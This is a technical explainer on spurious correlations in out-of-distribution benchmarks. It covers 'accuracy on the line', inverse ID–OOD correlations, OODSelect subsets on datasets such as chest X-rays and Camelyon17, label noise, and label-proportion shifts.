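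This explanation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. A shift that reverses a spurious association moves the mean against the weights that training put on the spurious feature. For a classifier that depends heavily on that feature, $\theta^\top\Delta$ may be close to $-1$, while for the core-only predictor it is 0. The deviation therefore differs greatly between the two in any number of dimensions. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can also be far from linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. An ordinary change of hospital or season has a similar effect if it happens to reverse a shortcut that most models have learned.

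### A line among models that share the shortcut

The definition covers all models, but a researcher can plot only the ones she has trained. If they all use the shortcut, a line through them is no evidence about the core-only predictor.

The table shows hypothetical networks on the version of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label in 70% of test images, which is a revealing shift. Each network follows colour on a randomly chosen set of images and either guesses or follows shape on the rest.

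| What the network does | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follows colour on 40% of images, guesses on 60% | 64 | 58 |
| Follows colour on 70%, guesses on 30% | 74.5 | 64 |
| Follows colour on all | 85 | 70 |
| Follows colour on 50%, shape on 50% | 80 | 72.5 |
| Follows shape on all | 75 | 75 |

All accuracies are in per cent.

A researcher who trained only networks like the first three would see a rising line and might reject the benchmark as misspecified. Training only networks like the last three would produce a falling line on the same test images, and a mix of the two kinds might show no trend.

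Training for longer or on more data may well produce networks of the first kind, which become better at the same rule. If so, thousands of them would show nothing more than a few dozen had. An explanation by Mania and Sra also suggests this. As Teney, Lin and colleagues summarise it in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), one reason for the lines is that a model rarely gets an example right when a more accurate model gets it wrong. A core-only predictor would regularly get the conflicting examples right when more accurate models got them wrong.

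Teney and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed inverse lines because their models were too similar. They tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals in which the task is to detect tumours. They began with ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. For each one they froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 ERM models. They also trained sets of 24 last layers at once, adding a penalty to the loss whenever two of them responded to the same features:

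$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the output of the frozen network for image $x$, and $g_i$ and $g_j$ are two of the last layers. The gradient shows which parts of $h$ a layer's prediction depends on, so the penalty pushes the layers to depend on different parts. Training 24 layers per run produced 24,000 more models.

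Among the ERM models that shared a pretraining seed, OOD accuracy usually fell as ID accuracy rose with further training, although the ID accuracies covered a narrow range and the pattern was faint for some seeds. The more diverse models covered a much wider range and made the decline obvious. Among these models, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, much as in the invented table.

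Whether the decline appeared depended on how the results were plotted as well as on the models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and put all ten pretraining seeds on one plot, the decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies. Wenzel and others (2022) had found the same band in an earlier large study, which reported no inverse patterns.

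Teney and colleagues then trained standard models on five more datasets and found inverse patterns in four. One was Waterbirds, a synthetic set of photographs in which the background predicts the kind of bird in training but misleads in the test. One would expect an inverse pattern there, although their OOD measure was worst-group accuracy, which is more sensitive to shortcuts than overall accuracy. Another was a collection of paper abstracts from different years, which the models sorted into 172 categories. That result is harder to interpret because one of the methods they compared adjusts for changes in how common the categories are, and such changes could produce some of the trade-off without any shortcut in the text.

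The term "misspecification" can cause confusion because the two papers use it differently. Teney and colleagues use it for a conflict between the ERM objective and OOD accuracy, where the best ERM solution is not the best OOD model. Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified when it lacks such a conflict. A dataset with a clear inverse line therefore shows misspecification in the first sense but is likely to be well-specified in the second.

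In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset. They kept adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 1,010 models on one dataset and 610 on another. This rule establishes that the correlation is stable for the kinds of model in the collection, but not that a different kind would lie on the same line. For example, on subsets of the test data chosen because trained models formed an inverse line, they found that models that had learned from images and text together, with no training on the task, formed a positive one. Salaudeen and colleagues do not regard this as evidence of robustness, since neither set of images was clearly in-distribution for those models.

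A positive line that comes from pooling very different examples may still be correct about the average, because the shortcut can help on some examples more than it hurts on others. But a verdict of "not revealing" for the whole set may not hold for every group of patients in it.

### A broken line without a revealing shift

The theorem shows that a revealing shift produces no tight positive line, but the lack of such a line does not prove that a shift is revealing, because many other things can break the line. Wenzel and others found pairs of datasets on which every model did badly OOD, whatever its ID accuracy, so the points lay along a flat line near the bottom of the plot. Such a shift may be too severe for any classifier to do well, even one that ignores every shortcut, and then it need not be revealing.

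Miller and colleagues found two exceptions that are hard to classify. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% in OOD accuracy. They attribute the shift largely to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue, which might or might not involve a shortcut. In the other case, they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. When the noise had the same variance at every pixel and was independent between pixels, $R^2$ was only 0.44. When it had the same pattern of variances and correlations as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

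Their Gaussian theory accounts for this difference. Noise that matches the images weakens every direction of the input in proportion, which preserves the line. Uniform noise obscures the directions in which images vary little and hardly affects the others, so models that use different directions lose different amounts of accuracy. Few people would accept grainy photographs as a test of whether a network has learned the right features, although by the strict definition of a core feature, the most affected directions could be called spurious because their relation to the label has changed.

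#### Label noise

The clearest counterexample involves no spurious association. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) study models that memorise wrong labels. In their linear model, a few signal features completely determine the true label, and the rest are nuisance features, irrelevant to the task. The distribution shift moves only the nuisance features. A classifier that used only the signal features would always be right, both before and after the shift.

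A classifier trained to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, has to use the nuisance features to reproduce the wrong labels, because the signal features point to the true ones. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for the smallest set of weights that fits the data exactly. Under a condition on the noise, at least one nuisance weight must be large.

Their main theorem gives three conditions under which such a classifier fails OOD. Suppose it uses $k$ nuisance features, and the sizes of their weights $w_i$ all lie between $\tau$ and $M$. That is the first condition. The second is that the shift pushes against these weights on average:

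$$-\frac{\sum_i w_i \nu_i}{\sum_i |w_i|} \ge \gamma > 0,$$

where $\nu_i$ is the mean shift of nuisance feature $i$. The third is that the classifier is never too confident, meaning that its largest positive score, $C$, is at most $\tau\gamma k$. If the shifts of the individual features are independent and sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, then any input that the classifier called positive changes sides with probability at least

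$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

As an invented example, suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, the shift pushes each nuisance feature by 0.5 in the harmful direction, $\sigma$ is 1, and the largest score is 2. If the classifier uses 50 nuisance features, $\Gamma$ is 0.25 and the theorem guarantees that at least 22% of the positive answers change. If it uses 100, $\Gamma$ is 4.5 and the guarantee rises to 99%, because the small pushes add up. The third condition can be relaxed so that only some inputs need to have low scores, and the guarantee then applies to that share of inputs.

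Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. Without label noise, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. As they increased the noise, the relationship weakened and became almost inverse. More training data raised ID accuracy, but it also increased the number of mislabelled examples to memorise and the number of nuisance features the classifier used, and OOD accuracy fell. The relationship was inverse when the shift was within 45 degrees of directly opposing the classifier's weights, and it became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees.

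If the nuisance features are pure noise, they cannot improve on the signal features, so the full-feature and core-only predictors are the same classifier. The shift is then not revealing under Salaudeen and colleagues' definition, however steeply the line slopes down. The trained models do rely on features they should ignore, but they learned to do so by memorising errors, since the training distribution contains no shortcut.

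The result on real images was more complicated. Sanyal and colleagues used a version of the satellite dataset FMoW with a planted association between region and label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. They used the original FMoW test set as the OOD test. They fine-tuned more than 400 models of five designs with various widths and settings.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
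|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Perfect | Inverse |
| Noisy | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker than without noise |
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |

Noisy labels alone did not reverse the line, since models that did not memorise them kept a positive one. In an appendix, Sanyal and colleagues also give evidence that the planted association was necessary for the reversal on their image datasets. The inverse line there therefore depended on the shortcut, the noise and memorisation, and a researcher couldn't tell from the plot alone how much each contributed.

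Their experiment on Colored MNIST has a similar ambiguity. Networks trained to zero training error formed a positive line at low label noise and an inverse one at higher noise. Memorisation could explain this, but so could label noise weakening the core feature. With clean labels, the shape of the digit always gives the right answer and colour adds nothing, so no change in colour can reveal reliance on it. In the original design, label noise makes colour the better guide in training, so the same change can reveal reliance on it. The satellite results support memorisation, because the noise was the same whether or not the models fitted it perfectly, although the models that didn't fit it perfectly also differed in size or training time.

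The last row of the table is relevant to the opposite inference, that a positive line means the test is not revealing. The training data contained a planted shortcut that the original test set lacked, and the line was still positive. The images may identify the objects so well that the region seldom changes the best answer, in which case the inference is correct. Or the shift may be revealing, but every model in the collection had learned the shortcut and none came close to the core-only predictor. Comparing these models with one trained on data without the planted association would help to decide between the two explanations.

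### Using the check

According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend, based on their theorem, that researchers give priority to benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is reasonable as a first filter, because the plot can be made without a list of shortcuts or labels for drains or backgrounds. Stanford HAI also quotes Salaudeen as saying that benchmarks with accuracy on the line "do not contain spurious correlations that models should ignore". The theorem does not support a claim that strong. In Colored MNIST with an 80% colour match, the spurious correlation is present, but using it still improves accuracy.

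The strength of the evidence from a positive line depends on its scatter and on which models were plotted. If the points lie within a known tolerance of the line, the researcher can rule out that the shift reveals reliance on any shortcut whose ID advantage is at least twice that tolerance, provided the core-only predictor would also lie on the line. The plot doesn't guarantee that it would. The researcher can test this assumption where it is most likely to fail by training some models to avoid a suspected shortcut, even if doing so lowers their ID accuracy. If those models lie well above the line, the line describes only the models that use the shortcut.

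A missing or inverse line is weaker evidence, because a revealing shift could produce it, but so could a shift too severe for any model, noise that affects some features more than others, or memorised labels. Distinguishing between these explanations requires naming a feature, measuring how its association with the label differs between the two distributions, and checking that the models that lose accuracy are the ones that use it.

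## Whether existing benchmarks contain revealing shifts

If a positive line is a sign that a shift is not revealing, few of the popular OOD benchmarks contain a revealing shift. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, whose shifts arise naturally, for example between hospitals. They found accuracy on the line in most of the datasets and listed the few they consider well-specified. A positive line with visible scatter can't exclude a revealing shift, so Salaudeen and colleagues are right to claim only, in their abstract, that the line suggests a dataset is misspecified. Stanford HAI goes too far in concluding that the datasets with a line are "therefore" misspecified.

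### The lines, dataset by dataset

For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and correlated their ID and OOD accuracies on the probit scale. The table also gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

| Benchmark | Task | OOD test data | Correlation | Rank correlation |
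|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Seven kinds of object | Sketches | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| VLCS | Five kinds of object | Photographs from another collection | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| TerraIncognita | Ten kinds of animal | A new wildlife-camera location | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal tissue | A new hospital | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal tissue | A new hospital | 0.80 | 0.48 |
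| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comments | Comments on other demographic groups | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Chest X-rays | Any abnormal finding or none | A fifth collection, from one institution | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All seven correlations are strongly positive, but some are better evidence than others. On PACS, the correlation is 0.81, so the line accounts for about 66% of the variation. If the models' ID probits have a standard deviation of 1, the typical deviation from the line is about 0.59. Even if no model deviated by more than that, the line would rule out only shortcuts with a probit advantage of at least 1.17, which is enough to raise accuracy from 75% to 97%. For hospital 4, the same calculation gives a minimum advantage of 0.28, so that line would rule out a shortcut as strong as the colour in Colored MNIST.

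The rank correlations are a further reason for caution. On VLCS the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.61 when computed on ranks, and on hospital 5 it falls from 0.80 to 0.48. A few very weak models probably inflate the original correlations, while among the better models ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy much less well. This may also explain why Miller and colleagues found such wide scatter on Camelyon17 among models with 95% ID accuracy.

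The result also depends on which domains the researcher pairs. Wenzel and others (2022) found no clear trend between TerraIncognita camera locations 46 and 38. When they paired sketches with photographs from PACS, their models formed a vertical band. Salaudeen and colleagues trained on three TerraIncognita locations, including 38, and tested on 46. Calling TerraIncognita or PACS misspecified as a whole is therefore an oversimplification.

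Other datasets are easier to classify. FMoW, the satellite collection in WILDS, has one of the tightest linear relationships between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy that Miller and colleagues found. Colored MNIST is at the other extreme, because its published probabilities give the core-only predictor a 65-point lead over the color-only predictor in the test domain. The audit also recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change an association without any action by the benchmark's designers.

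Stanford HAI writes that Salaudeen and colleagues found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments too, yet the full test set in the table has a correlation of 0.98. Both findings can be right if a shortcut hurts predictions on some comments and helps on enough others to compensate.

### What an average hides

If the shortcut gives the wrong label on a share $\pi$ of the test examples, a predictor that uses only the shortcut has accuracy $1-\pi$. A predictor that uses only the core features and is right 75% of the time is therefore more accurate only when $\pi$ exceeds 25%, as in Colored MNIST.

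Most networks use a mixture of features, so a more general version is useful. Let $g$ be the full-feature predictor's lead over the core-only predictor on aligned examples, and $l$ its deficit on conflicting ones. The full-feature predictor's overall lead is $(1-\pi)g - \pi l$, so the shift is revealing if and only if

$$\pi > \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

For example, a full-feature predictor might score 99% on aligned examples and 30% on conflicting ones, and a core-only predictor 85% and 80%. Then $g$ is 14 points, $l$ is 50, and the threshold is 22%. If one test example in five conflicts, the full-feature predictor still has higher overall accuracy, even though it scores 50 points lower on the conflicting examples.

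Pooling several test sources can hide a revealing shift. Suppose the shortcut disagrees with the label in 10% of examples at each of three hospitals and in 70% at a fourth, with equally many patients at each. A predictor that follows the shortcut scores 90% at the first three and 30% at the fourth, for an average of 75%. A predictor that uses only core features and scores 75% at every hospital has the same average. Testing at the fourth hospital alone would separate them by 45 points.

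Worst-group accuracy avoids this because it doesn't depend on how common each group is. Suppose one network scores 95% on aligned examples and 40% on conflicting ones, and another scores 90% and 60%. If 10% of examples conflict, the first network has the higher average accuracy, 89.5% against 87%, although its worst-group accuracy is 20 points lower. Average and worst-group accuracy can therefore show opposite trends on the same images, so the inverse pattern in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds doesn't imply one in average accuracy.

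Averages over domains have the same effect. A classifier that relies only on colour averages 60% accuracy over the three domains of Colored MNIST, but only 10% in one of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* adds a domain where colour matches the label 70% of the time, which would raise the average to 62.5% and leave the worst score at 10%.

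According to Stanford HAI, the audit recommends being wary of averages across datasets. In the tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, IRM once beat ERM by ten points on Colored MNIST, but that lead adds only 1.4 points to an average over seven datasets, and small losses on the other six can cancel it.

The same arithmetic applies to the lines. Divide an OOD set into a subset with share $w$ and the rest, and let $b_{\text{sub}}$ and $b_{\text{rest}}$ be the slopes when OOD accuracy on each part is plotted against ID accuracy. On the ordinary accuracy scale, the slope for the whole set is

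$$b = w\,b_{\text{sub}} + (1-w)\,b_{\text{rest}}.$$

A rising line can therefore contain a subset, even a large one, on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

### Searching for the inverse subset

If a benchmark includes labels for the spurious feature, a researcher can separate the conflicting examples directly. Most benchmarks don't. OODSelect, the method in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, instead searches for a subset of examples based on which models get which examples right.

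The researcher first trains many models on the ID data and measures each one's accuracy on held-out ID examples. Salaudeen and colleagues used more than 35 image architectures, from AlexNet to vision transformers, with various settings and kinds of pretraining. For the comments, they used language models from BERT to GPT-2. The researcher then runs every model on every OOD example and records whether it was right (1) or wrong (0) in a matrix $\mathbf{Z}$, with one row per model and one column per example.

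A small invented matrix shows what the search looks for.

| Model | ID accuracy | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Accuracy on all five | Accuracy on images 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 100 |
| B | 70 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 100 |
| C | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 50 |

All accuracies are in per cent.

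On all five images, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.95. On images 4 and 5 alone, the correlation is −0.89.

With real data, nobody can check every subset. OODSelect fixes the size $S$ of the subset and gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

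Here $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is the vector of the models' ID accuracies and $\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is the vector of their accuracies on the weighted OOD examples, both on the probit scale. The second term, with strength $\lambda$, penalises weights that do not add up to $S$. The weights tend to end up near 0 or 1, so they pick out a subset of the OOD examples. The researcher repeats the search for each subset size $S$.

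A search over so many subsets could easily find one on which the particular models in the matrix happen to do badly. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore split the models at random, using 60% to learn the weights, 20% to choose among versions of the search, and 20% to measure the final correlation. Every correlation they report for a subset comes from models that were not used to choose it.

### What the search found

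The most striking result is for chest X-rays, where the correlation is 0.86 on the full set of 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. (The appendix gives 0.85 and −0.46 for the same sizes.) On TerraIncognita, the correlation falls from 0.89 on all 6,122 images to −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

Salaudeen and colleagues count a subset as inverse if its correlation is −0.3 or lower. The next table gives the largest such subset for each dataset.

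| OOD test set | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share of the test set | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
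| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues report that the rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. That is true for the chest X-rays, CivilComments, VLCS and TerraIncognita, but on PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may explain the negative correlation there. The PACS result is weak in any case, since its standard error is 0.17.

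The subset sizes are only approximate. For CivilComments, Salaudeen and colleagues tried 25,000 comments and then 50,000, where the correlation was 0.98, so the true limit could be anywhere between those sizes. The search can also miss subsets that exist. On hospital 4, it reached a correlation of −0.99 with 5,000 images but only 0.07 with 2,500, although a random half of the larger subset would probably have had a correlation almost as negative as the whole. A failed search by OODSelect is therefore only weak evidence that no such subset exists.

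Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with subsets chosen in three other ways. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, which was 0.89 for 1,000 random TerraIncognita images, the same as for the full set. Small size alone therefore does not explain the inverse correlation in their subsets.

They also chose the images that looked least like the training data, as measured by CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. These subsets did not reproduce the negative correlations found with OODSelect, and ten such images from PACS had a correlation of 0.52. This agrees with the earlier argument that a large change in appearance is not necessarily a revealing shift.

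The third comparison used the examples that the models most often got wrong, to check whether OODSelect was just finding difficult or mislabelled images. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the correlations as near zero. Many are exactly 0.00, probably because every model got every chosen example wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. Others are clearly negative, such as −0.44 for 7,500 chest X-rays and −0.51 for 500 images from hospital 5. With 2,500 images from hospital 5, the rank correlation was −0.74 for the most-misclassified subset and 0.26 for the OODSelect subset. Difficulty could therefore still explain part of the pattern, at least on hospital 5.

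### How large an inverse subset really is

The subset covers 77% of the X-rays, but the better models don't necessarily do worse on each of those X-rays. In the small matrix, image 5 is the only image that the better models get wrong and the worse ones get right. Every model gets image 4 right, so adding it doubles the size of the subset but doesn't change the correlation, because it gives every model one more correct answer. A real test set may contain thousands of images that every model gets right, and the search can add them to make the subset larger.

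An inverse subset can include images on which better models do better, provided enough other images outweigh them. If accuracy falls with ID accuracy on a share $q$ of the images and rises equally steeply on the rest, the subset can contain almost $2q$ of the images and still have a negative slope. A 77% subset would then need about 39% of the images to have negative slopes. It could need far fewer if many of the other images in it had slopes near zero.

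The correlation also doesn't measure how steep the decline is. For the line across all the X-rays to rise, accuracy on the other 16,433 must rise more than 3.3 times as steeply as it falls on the 55,000. This calculation ignores the probit scale, but it suggests that the better models lose a little accuracy on the large subset and gain much more on the rest. A hospital deciding whether to worry would want to know how many percentage points the better models lose on the large subset.

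### Whether the cause is a shortcut

Salaudeen and colleagues tested on held-out models, so the inverse pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of the models they used in the search. Because a random split puts similar models on both sides, such as 50-layer and 152-layer versions of the same network, they repeated the test with each family of architectures kept on one side. The correlations changed in strength, but not enough to alter the conclusions. Their example is the chest X-rays, where the effect was already strongest.

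The final correlations were measured on the same images that the search selected for showing an inverse correlation, with no held-out examples. To confirm a shortcut, a researcher would have to identify what the selected images have in common, collect new images with that property, and check that better models do worse on those too.

An inverse subset can exist even when there is no spurious feature. Suppose a core feature gives the right answer for 90% of images in both distributions. Each network follows the core feature on a share $t$ of the images and guesses on the rest, so its ID accuracy is $0.5 + 0.4t$. On the 10% of test images where the core feature is misleading, the network is right only when it guesses, so its accuracy there is $0.5 - 0.5t$. Networks with higher ID accuracy therefore have lower accuracy on those images. OODSelect would find these images, and the inverse correlation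 would also hold for held-out models of any architecture.

Wrong test labels have the same effect. With two labels, a network that gives the true answer with probability $a$ agrees with a wrong label with probability $1-a$. The probit of $1-a$ is the negative of the probit of $a$, so mislabelled images form a perfect inverse line if each network gives the true answer equally often on both distributions. The chest X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines, so a network that learned the training collections' guidelines well could lose accuracy wherever the test collection's guidelines differ. Sanyal and colleagues obtained an inverse line with noisy training labels, which also doesn't require a shortcut in the training distribution.

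Salaudeen and colleagues write that a large sign-flipping subset is evidence of "latent structure or spurious shortcuts". The example with a misleading core feature has latent structure but no shortcut. The same explanation is plausible for the 6% subset on PACS, but it would be strained for the whole pattern in CivilComments, where the correlation stays at −0.96 on nearly half the comments, unless much of that half is padding.

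#### The evidence of coherence

To argue that their subsets are not arbitrary, Salaudeen and colleagues first checked whether searches for subsets of different sizes chose the same examples. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index (the number of examples in both subsets divided by the number in either), rescaled so that 0 is the overlap of random subsets and 1 means that each smaller subset lies entirely inside the next. The overlap was above the random level for every dataset. But each search used the same matrix, so any procedure that reliably picks the most inverse columns would pass this check, whether or not the examples have anything in common.

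The X-rays also came with patient records. About 39% of the selected images and 38% of all the images had no abnormal finding, so the search did not simply select patients with one label. However, the selected patients differed significantly from the full set in sex, race, support devices and a miscellaneous category of pleural conditions. Support devices are the closest category in these records to the chest drain.

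The share with a pleural condition in the miscellaneous category was 68% in the subset and 61% overall. These figures can't have the same denominator as the 39%, since at most 61% of the subset could then show any condition, which is less than the 68% reported. They may count only images whose records mention the category.

A feature can become more or less common without its association with the label changing. For example, support devices could be more common in the subset than in the training data but predict an abnormal finding equally well in both. Even a small difference in frequency can be statistically significant in a sample of 55,000 images. It would be more relevant to compare how often patients with a device have a finding in the training data and in the subset.

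For TerraIncognita, Salaudeen and colleagues compared the images by eye. Those left out of the subset resemble the training data, with bobcats in daylight at the centre of the frame. The selected ones include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images. The researchers suggest that daylight may be a spurious feature. The differences are consistent with this, but a partly hidden bobcat is also harder to recognise.

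Salaudeen and colleagues then tried to automate the description, using one model to caption the images, another to propose phrases that set the subset apart, and a third to rank the phrases. The results for TerraIncognita included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible for an outdoor camera. Some phrases for other datasets were implausible. One for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", though its labels are bird, car, chair, dog and person, and one for PACS was "extreme weather conditions", though every test image is a sketch. They acknowledge that the procedure was not reliable.

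They also argue that some shortcuts may be impossible to describe in words. For example, networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and people have not been able to see how. This is a fair reason not to dismiss a subset because nobody can describe it, but also not to assume that the cause is a shortcut. The original benchmarks have the same weakness, since their designers usually chose the test data by hospital or location without saying which spurious association was supposed to fail there.

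Salaudeen and colleagues have released the subsets and recommend them as evaluation targets. However, the search chose examples on which a particular population of models fails in a particular pattern. A new model that makes different errors may do well on them without relying any less on spurious features. Interpreting such a score as robustness would be misleading, so it would be useful to include a control group of models that are equally unusual but were not specially trained to avoid shortcuts.

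### Whether a benchmark can be misspecified in itself

Salaudeen and colleagues discuss an opposing view, which they attribute to Wenzel and others, that a correlation is not spurious if it holds in aggregate. This view has merit because if a feature helps in the training data and keeps helping on data from new hospitals, cameras and years, a classifier that ignores it will make more mistakes in practice. Even a feature that looks odd counts as a core feature if its relation to the label never changes.

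Aggregate performance is a narrow measure of harm. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of occupation and gender, which are associated almost everywhere because of historical and structural bias. A benchmark collected from the real world contains this association in both its training and test data. A model that uses it will appear to generalise well while failing people who don't fit the pattern.

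As with the chest drain, the disagreement is partly about which distributions to consider. An association that is stable across large natural populations becomes spurious if we treat the women in a mostly male occupation as a separate distribution. The reply is convincing for a group like this because we can describe the group without looking at the model's errors and have a reason to care about it.

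This argument is less convincing for a subset that we know only through the errors. For any imperfect feature, we can collect the examples on which it is wrong. If every such collection counted as a distribution, no imperfect feature would be a core feature, and the distinction between core and spurious features would be useless. An OODSelect subset is therefore best treated as a starting point for investigation. Once someone finds that it contains, say, mostly patients without support devices, we can begin to argue about harm.

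Salaudeen and colleagues have also made their claims slightly milder. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the positive line is "often" an artifact of aggregation, but in the conference version they wrote that it "can be" one. The experiments support the milder version well.

A benchmark that is misspecified for one purpose can still suit another. The audit assessed benchmarks as tests of robustness to spurious correlations, and in a 2024 workshop paper Salaudeen and colleagues examined whether they can serve as proxy tests of causal representation learning. PACS may be poor for both purposes but still be a good test of whether a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons can recognise a giraffe in a sketch.

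*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits NICO++ with showing that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. The paper's own benchmark, for models that combine several kinds of input, adds tests with corrupted inputs and with one kind of input missing. These tests are useful for a system whose microphone might fail, but they will expose reliance on a shortcut only if the corruption or missing input disturbs the shortcut more than the core features.

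*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* reports experiments with planted correlations in which a model trained on data from the test environment scored exceptionally well there by relying completely on the planted correlation. Whether that score is useful depends on the model's purpose. It is the right score for a hospital that will use the model only on patients from that environment, but it is close to useless for one that plans to pass the model on to other hospitals, where the correlation may not hold.

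## When a fall in accuracy has another cause

Suppose a classifier scores 95% at the hospital that supplied its training images and 80% at another. Reliance on the drain could explain the drop, but so could a blurrier scanner, images unlike any in training, or a different proportion of sick patients. The earlier sections describe the conditions under which reliance will lower a score. To infer reliance from a lower score, a researcher needs to rule out the other causes.

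### Harder images and unfamiliar ones

A shift can lower accuracy by making the core feature less predictive of the label. In the Gaussian example, halving the core mean lowered the core-only predictor's accuracy by 15 points, although it used no shortcut.

How much a shift lowers accuracy also depends on which feature is the label. Wiles and colleagues trained networks on dSprites, a synthetic set of coloured shapes, and left some colours out of the training data. When the label was shape, not every method generalised well to the unseen colours. When the label was colour and some shapes were left out instead, all 19 methods generalised perfectly. Presumably a network can easily recognise colour in any shape, but how it recognises shape may depend on the colours it has seen.

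Inputs that never occur in training cause a related problem, because training doesn't determine how the network responds to them. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) imitated a camera glitch by drawing a line through one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 photograph and making the line brighter in the test images. The line carried no information about the label, but the network's accuracy still fell by at least 27 percentage points.

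They then repeated the experiment after erasing the photograph from the third channel, leaving only the line. The brighter line no longer reduced accuracy. The original network had apparently been recognising objects partly from a faint copy of the photograph that was mixed with the line in that channel, and the brighter line corrupted that copy. Someone who saw only the fall in accuracy might have concluded that the network used the line as a shortcut.

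### Changed label proportions

If a classifier's false positive and false negative rates differ, its accuracy changes when the proportion of sick patients changes. This can put the core-only predictor ahead. Suppose that 95% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, as do 25% of those without. The lung looks collapsed in 70% of patients with a pneumothorax and 10% of those without, and the two signs are independent within each label. If half the patients have a pneumothorax, the most accurate classifier predicts pneumothorax exactly when there is a drain, whether or not the lung looks collapsed.

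| | 50% have a pneumothorax | 10% have a pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Full-feature predictor (follows the drain) | 85 | 77 |
| Core-only predictor (follows the lung) | 80 | 88 |

All figures are accuracy in per cent.

This shift meets the definition of a revealing shift used so far, even though doctors drain sick and healthy patients at the same rates as before. The full-feature predictor is now less accurate than the other predictor because it raises more false alarms, and healthy patients are now the large majority. If the researcher averages the accuracy on sick and healthy patients, giving each group equal weight, the predictors return to their original scores of 85% and 80%.

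The change also looks like a weaker association if the researcher measures the association as the probability of disease given a drain, which falls from 79% to 30%. Before she concludes that the association has changed, she should compare how common drains are within each label, or reweight the test data to match the label proportions in training.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, divide distribution shifts into two components. Diversity shift comes from feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, such as a drawing style absent from training. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but have a different relation to the label. If $p$ is the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution and $z$ a value of the non-causal features, the two quantities are

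$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac12\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac12\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz,$$

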